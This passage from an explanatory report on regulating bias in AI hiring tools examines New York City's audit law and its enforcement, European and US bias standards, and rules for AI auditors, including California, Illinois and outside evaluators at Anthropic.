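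New York's rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. According to JD Supra, the auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough for a reliable estimate. An auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is more than enough. With 200 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of four, even though one person moving above the median would change that group's scoring rate by 25 percentage points.

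### Why missing audits prove so little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices as if they were looking for work. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Even among the 267 with vacancies in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

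The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't meet the city's definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or posting an audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

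The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*) that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to do this. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, but a low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. The federal retreat from disparate impact may have reduced this risk, but private and state claims remain.

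### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright and colleagues, partly because each audit reports many ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women overall, which is good evidence for requiring the combined categories.

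Some audits had little to do with the tool in use. An auditor can use test data if an employer doesn't have enough records, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. The rules also let employers that use the same tool pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the city's definition requires.

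Missing data were an even more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculations left those people out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 450 of 1,000 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 450 ÷ 1,200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08.

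By this method, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind it is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Some software providers have used such audits to describe their tools as free of bias, but even the lower figure is a good reason not to do so.

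### The Comptroller's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published on 2 December 2025. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

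The 17 findings are potential violations, so they don't show that 17 companies broke the law. The 32 companies are also an unusual sample, because DCWP took them from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison shows that the city missed problems in documents it reviewed, but it doesn't measure how many employers failed to publish an audit when they should have.

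Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff tried to complain through 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if every call had reached DCWP, it might not have received many complaints, because applicants who never learn about a tool have no reason to call.

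Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. The city's reply supports the Comptroller's interpretation, since DCWP blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. DCWP also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the agency had hardly looked for any.

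DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But as Timko and Schmidt report, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

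### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described these changes in November, about ten months after Levine took charge. His early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

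These changes make it easier for DCWP to examine complicated software, but they are not evidence that it has started to enforce the audit requirement. To find employers that publish nothing, DCWP would probably also have to reconsider its 2025 decision not to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. In May 2026, council members introduced a bill that would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI. The office would have an online portal and could recommend enforcement.

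The audit requirement appears to be unchanged. The city's page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rules that took effect on 5 July 2023. Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how these tools affect employees, which might lead to amendments.

### A weak standard or weak enforcement?

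The published audits are the best evidence that the city needed a fuller standard. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the flaws they found to employers or auditors breaking the rules. An auditor can follow the rules and still use pooled data, exclude people whose race is unknown and measure scores at a cut-off that no employer uses. Stricter enforcement would not correct these flaws. Cen and Alur note that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

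Auditors have made similar criticisms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience conducting audits under the law, warns that audit quality will be inconsistent without standard procedures. It also argues that an audit must end in a clear result, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes building software to run the required tests and identifies problems with data reliability, the choice of metrics and the groups covered. Audit firms would gain work from a more demanding standard, but the published audits support much of their criticism.

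The weak standard doesn't explain why so few employers published anything, because the required arithmetic is simple and the law doesn't penalize a bad result. A stricter standard might have made publication rarer. If the city had required a ratio of at least 0.8 but kept the same definition of a covered tool, an employer with a ratio of 0.7 would have had another reason to say that the law didn't cover its tool because recruiters gave the score no more weight than anything else.

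The law's scope and the city's passivity seem to explain the shortage of audits. Better complaint handling would help, but an inspector would still need interviews and internal records to learn how much weight recruiters gave a score, and so whether the law applied. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result, so that an inspector could tell from the product whether the law applied. They also propose that employers send audits in a consistent format to one public repository, which would make missing reports easier to notice.

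Enforcement and wider scope have limits, because even if every employer in the city had complied fully, DCWP would have had a complete set of impact ratios but no power under this law to make anyone improve a bad one. Wright and colleagues therefore also suggest a minimum ratio, although any figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

They still give the law some credit for creating a market for auditors and making some employers measure what their tools do. No one knows whether it has reduced discrimination. The employer that kept its tools out of New York hiring is also hard to count as a success, because nobody has to audit the people who make those decisions instead.

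## What would a basic standard for bias contain?

A bias standard specifies which groups, measures, tolerances and tests apply when checking a system for bias. New York's audit rules cover only part of what such a standard needs.

### A standard for one CV-screening tool

Suppose a provider sells software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for bookkeeping jobs. The table lists the parts of a basic standard, with an example entry for each that applies to this tool. A regulator might reasonably choose other entries.

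| Part | What it settles | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system and use the finding covers | Version 3.1, shortlisting bookkeepers in one country, with the cut-off score employers use |
| Groups | Whom to compare | Women and men, ethnic groups, people under and over 50, and women and men within each ethnic group |
| Measure | What should be equal, and why | Share shortlisted among applicants who meet the advertised requirements, because the employer said it wanted such people |
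| Tolerance | The largest acceptable gap | 5 percentage points, fixed before the test |
| Data and sample size | Whose applications to use, and how many | Real applications from the past year, including 5,000 men and 5,000 women who meet the requirements |
| Test procedure | How to run the test | Compare shortlisting rates with 95% margins of error, then resubmit 1,000 CVs with only the name changed |
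| Mitigation | What follows a failure | Find the cause, change the tool and test it on new applications |
| Retesting | When the finding expires | After any change to the model or cut-off, and at least once a year |
| Records | What the provider keeps | The reasons for each choice and the results of every test, including failures |

The measure is a form of equal opportunity in which "qualified" means meeting the advertised requirements, such as a certificate and two years' recent experience. It therefore doesn't rely on the employer's past opinions of applicants. But the measure wouldn't detect a problem if the requirement for recent experience unfairly excluded women returning from a career break.

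The tolerance should be fixed before testing, so that a provider that finds a gap of 6 points can't then decide that 7 is acceptable. The standard also has to say who has the burden of proof. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and the tool shortlists 200 of 500 qualified men and 185 of 500 qualified women. The gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The tool passes if a critic has to show that the gap is above 5 points, but fails if the provider has to show that it is below 5. With 5,000 people in each group and the same rates, the margin of error would shrink to about 2 points, giving a range of 1.1 to 4.9 points for the gap, and the tool would pass either way.

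Putting the burden on the provider is a problem when a group is small. If only 600 qualified applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 5,000 to the majority, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the tool passes only if the measured gap is below 1 point. A tool that treated both groups identically would fail about a third of the time. The standard therefore needs a rule for small groups, such as collecting applications for longer or relying more on paired tests.

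The records matter because a provider could keep testing a tool until it passed by chance. If a tool's true gap is exactly 5 points, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one test. A provider that ran 20 tests on separate samples and reported only the best result would have about a 40% chance of reporting a pass.

### What existing documents cover

Several organisations have published documents that would help a provider fill in this table. ISO and IEC, which write international standards together, issued a technical report on bias in AI systems (TR 24027) in 2021. Their *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. IEEE, an engineers' association, has a standard on algorithmic bias (IEEE 7003-2024). In the United States, NIST published a guide to identifying and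 managing bias (SP 1270) in 2022 and a more general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

| Part | Useful material | What the provider still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and groups | IEEE 7003 covers the limits of a system's intended use, and TS 12791 covers identifying stakeholders | Which groups to compare |
| Measure | TR 24027 describes several fairness measures | Which one to use |
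| Tolerance | TS 12791 places acceptance criteria at the start of a project | The figure |
| Data and sample size | TS 12791 covers data sources and labels, and IEEE 7003 covers the choice of test data | How many people are enough |
| Test procedure | TS 12791 separates checks on the data from tests of the running system | The pass rule |
| Mitigation | TS 12791 lists changes to data and to training | Which change is worth its cost |
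| Retesting | TS 12791 covers re-evaluation and outside changes, and NIST's framework calls for continuing measurement | What triggers a new test |
| Records | IEEE 7003 uses a "bias profile" to document decisions | What to publish |

TR 24027 and SP 1270 mainly describe bias rather than set requirements. SP 1270 explains that bias can come from institutions and human judgement as well as from data and calculations, which is useful to a provider that checks only its dataset. NIST's framework is voluntary and expressly leaves risk tolerance to the organisation using it. IEEE 7003 comes closer to setting requirements, but they concern the process an organisation follows, and a provider could follow that process carefully and still accept a large gap between groups.

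TS 12791 is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. CEN, one of the main European standards bodies, approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that TS 12791 and a related European document on data quality avoid the questions of what bias is and how to correct it, because agreeing on the answers is politically sensitive. An international body would have to find wording acceptable to countries with different discrimination laws. Europe has common fundamental rights to start from, but Davis and Schmidt still consider the task formidable.

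### The European draft

The EU's AI Act treats software used in hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of such systems to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The Act sets no method for measuring bias and no limit on how much is acceptable. A draft European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to supply more detail. It opened for public comment in October 2026.

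According to Napolitano, the draft would make the provider of the CV tool identify the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article covers age, disability, religion, language and social origin, as well as sex and race, so it is much broader than New York's list. For each risk, the provider would choose a measure, justify the choice and fix a tolerance before testing. The provider would record these decisions in a bias profile, as part of the system's technical documentation. The draft also acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every measure at once.

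The draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, so in the CV example a test with 500 men and 500 women would not be enough to pass.

Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. For the CV tool, the output is the shortlist and the outcome is who gets an interview or a job. Suppose the tool shortlists 40 men and 40 women from groups of equal size but ranks most of the men higher, and recruiters interview only the top 20. A test of the shortlist would find no gap, but far more men than women would get interviews. Mandatory outcome tests would catch this, but employers usually hold the interview records, so the law would have to make them share those records with the provider.

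The draft therefore covers most rows of the table but leaves the provider to fill in the most disputed ones. A regulator could tell whether the provider had chosen a measure and a tolerance, but would have to judge for itself whether they were good choices.

### How the law came to wait for its standards

The draft matters because it could become a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that the provider meets the corresponding requirements. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements in product laws and left the technical detail to standards bodies.

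The Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act appeared. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026. On 29 May 2026 the Council and Parliament adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules for AI built into certain regulated products will apply from August 2028.

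The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to run its work, and does not settle how to test a hiring tool for bias. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments by the end of January.

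EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of public comment to the Official Journal. If comments on the bias draft closed in early 2027 and the remaining steps took as long, the finished standard would appear that autumn, shortly before the law applies. A dispute over fairness measures could easily delay it. The European Commission can write its own "common specifications" if a standard proves inadequate, but it told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no current plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

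Adopting an international document wouldn't necessarily be quicker. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on managing AI, for the quality management requirement, but rejected it because its overall aim and idea of risk differed from the Act's.

### What providers would still decide

Because the common fairness measures conflict, the choice of measure can decide whether a tool passes. Under the European draft, a provider could choose equal opportunity, give a good reason and set a tolerance the tool can meet. The written reason is still useful because an authority can challenge it. But two providers could follow the same standard using different measures and tolerances, so an employer comparing their tools would learn little from their compliance.

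Read narrowly, the draft's scope could also let a company write a disparity into its specification and then treat it as intended. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German standards institute's summary of the draft, says the document includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The word "includes" suggests the scope is wider, and the duty to consider the groups in Article 21 should limit such a reading, but clearer wording would help.

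Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, the standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests. A provider's choice of measure and tolerance need not be arbitrary if it is justified, but two competent teams couldn't reproduce each other's verdict on a tool unless they used the same ones. When the Commission reviewed all its draft AI standards in February 2025, the level of technical detail was one of the main problems it found.

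Napolitano is more worried about who sees and checks the choices. Providers will assess most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit themselves, without an outside audit before release. They can also declare that a system in one of these areas isn't high-risk. The bias profile goes to the authorities, and a rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Discrimination may then come to light only if someone happens to investigate, as Global Witness did with Facebook, or challenges a decision, as a person refused credit did in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A public summary of the groups, measure, tolerance and result would help, and would reveal very little about how the model works.

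### A closed drafting committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the AI standards. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't see its agendas, minutes or members' affiliations. The committee's rules keep working documents inside the standards bodies. Its code of conduct restricts what members can reveal about who else took part in a discussion and who those people worked for.

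The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. But according to the trade union newsletter, only 146 of 195 eligible people responded, and the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 came from outside industry and all 49 people who didn't respond worked for companies, the outside share would be only 38%. This assumption is extreme, but the Commission can't easily rule it out because the membership list it can see shows only which national body appointed each expert.

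The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay staff to attend meetings for years. The EU funds groups that represent other interests. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their standards work, including AI. ANEC has experts in every working group on AI, and the unions lead the committee's work on inclusiveness. But the Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process make participation difficult for such groups.

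In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this interest doesn't extend to drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided this point.

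Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still asked the Commission to use its existing means to make the drafting more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. prEN 18283 was still a draft at the time, so greater openness could still affect it.

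### Why leave the detail to technical bodies?

Legislators would struggle to write all of this themselves. Davis and Schmidt note that general, technology-neutral laws let specialists fill in the detail and revise it as methods change. Standards also make it easier to work with other countries and give companies more certainty about how to comply. The Commission adds that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. For example, a committee without anyone who had built a hiring tool might require data that no employer keeps.

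These arguments are strongest for sample sizes, test procedures and retesting. A statistician can explain why 500 applicants are too few to show that a gap is below 5 points, and most statisticians will agree. Expertise helps much less in deciding whether the limit should be 5 points or 2, which depends on how to weigh a rejected applicant's interests against an employer's costs. Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle such questions alone, and think agreement among groups with conflicting interests may be impossible.

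They also point out that bias depends heavily on context, so a single standard for every kind of AI may be too vague or too rigid. Standards for particular uses might avoid this. In early 2026, for example, ISO and IEC members were voting on whether to start a specification for bias in healthcare organisations. A similar document for hiring could define "qualified" and name a default measure, although someone with public authority would still need to approve the tolerance.

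In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation in general. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law aims to speed up drafting and give smaller companies more representation. Faster drafting could help with missed deadlines, but a small software company and a rejected applicant may want quite different tolerances for bias.

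### Colorado and California

US states have mostly turned to other safeguards. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

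Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must affect the decision and be more than a trivial factor in it. An employer that gave a CV score the same weight as an interview would probably be covered by this law, though perhaps not by New York City's.

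The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. After a rejection, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. Applicants can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, adds that developers must tell the companies using their tools about intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

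These duties don't include testing for bias. If the CV tool rejected a woman, she could learn which data counted against her and ask a person to reconsider, but she wouldn't learn that the tool shortlisted qualified women less often than qualified men. She could still bring a claim under the state's discrimination laws. The developer and the employer would then share liability according to fault, which gives both a reason to test the tool even though SB 26-189 doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much to allow.

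The rules implementing the law were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the earlier law. But in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline, so an employer would be taking a risk by counting on a delay.

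California's new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only when a business above certain size or data thresholds uses software to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The business must explain this use beforehand and let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would have good reason to test its CV tool for bias, and would first have to decide how large a gap it could defend.

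## Who checks the auditors?

An employer that wants people to believe its CV-screening tool is fair will probably hire an outside firm to test it. Few governments restrict who can sell such a test, so the firm's name on a report may mean very little. An auditor standard sets rules for who may audit, how independent and competent they must be, and what methods they must use.

### A small trade without common rules

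In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published what they described as the first comprehensive survey of AI auditing. The team included Raji and Buolamwini, who had audited the face-analysis services. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI or did related work, and received 152 replies to a questionnaire. Only 56 of those who replied had taken part in an audit. Most were in the United States or Europe, so the survey provides little evidence about auditors elsewhere.

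The team found few widely adopted standards. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told them that AI auditing was still "sort of an aspirational category". Their recommendations included mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards and a formal system for evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors.

Clients were also scarce. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, explained the usual reason in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* Companies' lawyers feared that if an audit found a problem the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer deny knowing about it.

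Some laws now create demand for AI auditors, as New York City's did for auditors of hiring tools, but the profession may not be ready to meet it. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the state's new law describes a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

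### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. After critics called its analysis of video interviews biased, it hired ORCAA. In January 2021 HireVue issued a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that its predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA had examined only one use of HireVue's software, a hiring test for early-career candidates. It interviewed HireVue's staff and customers, job candidates and fairness experts, and identified concerns for HireVue to address, but it did not examine the code or the training data. An employer that used HireVue to recruit experienced managers could easily have taken the press release as approval of its own assessment, which ORCAA had not audited.

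HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use, that the two had picked a representative one, and that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. HireVue also said its press release named the specific scenario. These points are reasonable because an audit of one defined use can be more informative than a vague review of a whole company. But HireVue, not ORCAA, decided how to present the finding to the public. HireVue said it had made the report public, while Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that critics objected to a nondisclosure agreement readers had to accept. Such an agreement would make it harder for a reader to correct a misleading summary.

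Another hiring company, pymetrics, arranged a more technical audit. Outside researchers examined its code, tested the software on deliberately biased data and published their full method at an academic conference. But pymetrics paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so other researchers objected when the company advertised the result as a "third-party audit".

### What an auditor standard has to settle

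A standard that dealt only with technical skill would not have prevented either dispute. The table lists what a fuller one would cover.

| Matter | What the standard has to settle | What can happen without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | What auditors must know and how they prove it | A firm calculates impact ratios correctly but overlooks the applicants missing from the data |
| Independence | Which ties to the provider disqualify an auditor | A firm approves a tool it helped to design |
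| Payment | Who chooses the auditor and who pays | The provider drops a strict firm and hires a lenient one |
| Access | What the provider must let the auditor see | The provider picks the test data |
| Method | Which tests to run and which records to keep | Nobody can repeat the audit |
| Liability | Who answers for a wrong finding | The auditor loses nothing by passing a biased tool |
| Publication | What the public sees and who may remove parts of it | The provider publishes only favourable audits, or only the favourable sentences |

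Payment is an especially difficult problem because auditors get most of their money from the companies they audit. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

### The laws in California, Illinois and Virginia

Three US states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two bills on 9 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

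| Law | What it demands | When | Who writes the detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state must set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) | By 1 January 2028 | The Government Operations Agency, with working groups |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and follow rules on independence, competence and reports | From 1 January 2029 | The law sets basic rules and the same agency can add to them, while methods come from industry standards |
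| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 | Nobody in particular, since the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission must study whether to create a framework for IVOs | Report due 1 November 2026 | Nobody yet |

The first law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire an IVO. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. Under an earlier version, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a new commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems as well as criteria for auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are only a first step towards audit requirements.

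Lawmakers also changed how courts would treat an audit. One draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), presumed that developers of certified systems had taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption to win. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case, which seems wiser while nobody knows how often auditors are wrong.

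California's register will have stricter rules than New York City, which simply requires an independent auditor. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), auditors may not examine their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit. A firm cannot assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months. The report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and members of the public can report misconduct. Auditors that break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

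Some of these rules were stronger in earlier drafts. One draft would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed law forbids this only during the audit. The same draft required documents to support any claim that an auditor's methods were accurate, but the signed law requires only a description of the claim's basis.

Opponents of the register wanted objective standards for auditors to come first, as Citizen Portal reported from a committee hearing. The signed law partly supports their point, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Still, a register can record who does audits and what they claim about their methods, which would help whoever writes those standards.

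Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer may require it to read documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

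The bill's first version contained less about auditors. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then added rules on competence and content. But the developer still writes much of what the auditor checks. It must publish a safety framework that defines its own risk thresholds, and the auditor examines whether the developer has one and follows it. A developer could therefore set lax thresholds and pass the audit by following them.

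Virginia has required only a study so far. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says legislators there could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### What could help with bias

These laws mainly concern the safety of the most capable AI models. The Illinois audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They cover "catastrophic risk", meaning an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A small company selling a biased CV tool is outside the law. Virginia's study is about preventing injury and property damage, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), so it doesn't address discrimination either.

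California's definition is broader. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which includes rules against discrimination. From 2029, a firm that checks how an employer keeps its hiring tool within those rules would probably have to register. A firm that only calculates impact ratios might argue that it isn't assessing internal controls. Campaigners and journalists who test a product from outside could make the same argument, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", so clearer wording would protect them.

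The duty to disclose gaps in access would be particularly useful in bias audits, because a registered auditor would have to tell the client if it had relied on query access alone. But under the law, the report goes only to the audited company, which could keep it secret or summarise it as selectively as critics accused HireVue of doing. The Illinois rule on publication would be a sensible addition.

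Publishing an audit can hurt the company being audited. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. Cooley advises AI companies, and its clients may respond by keeping audits narrow or asking lawyers to supervise them. O'Neil lost clients over the same worry in 2021, when audits were voluntary.

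### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have admitted outside evaluators without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

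METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

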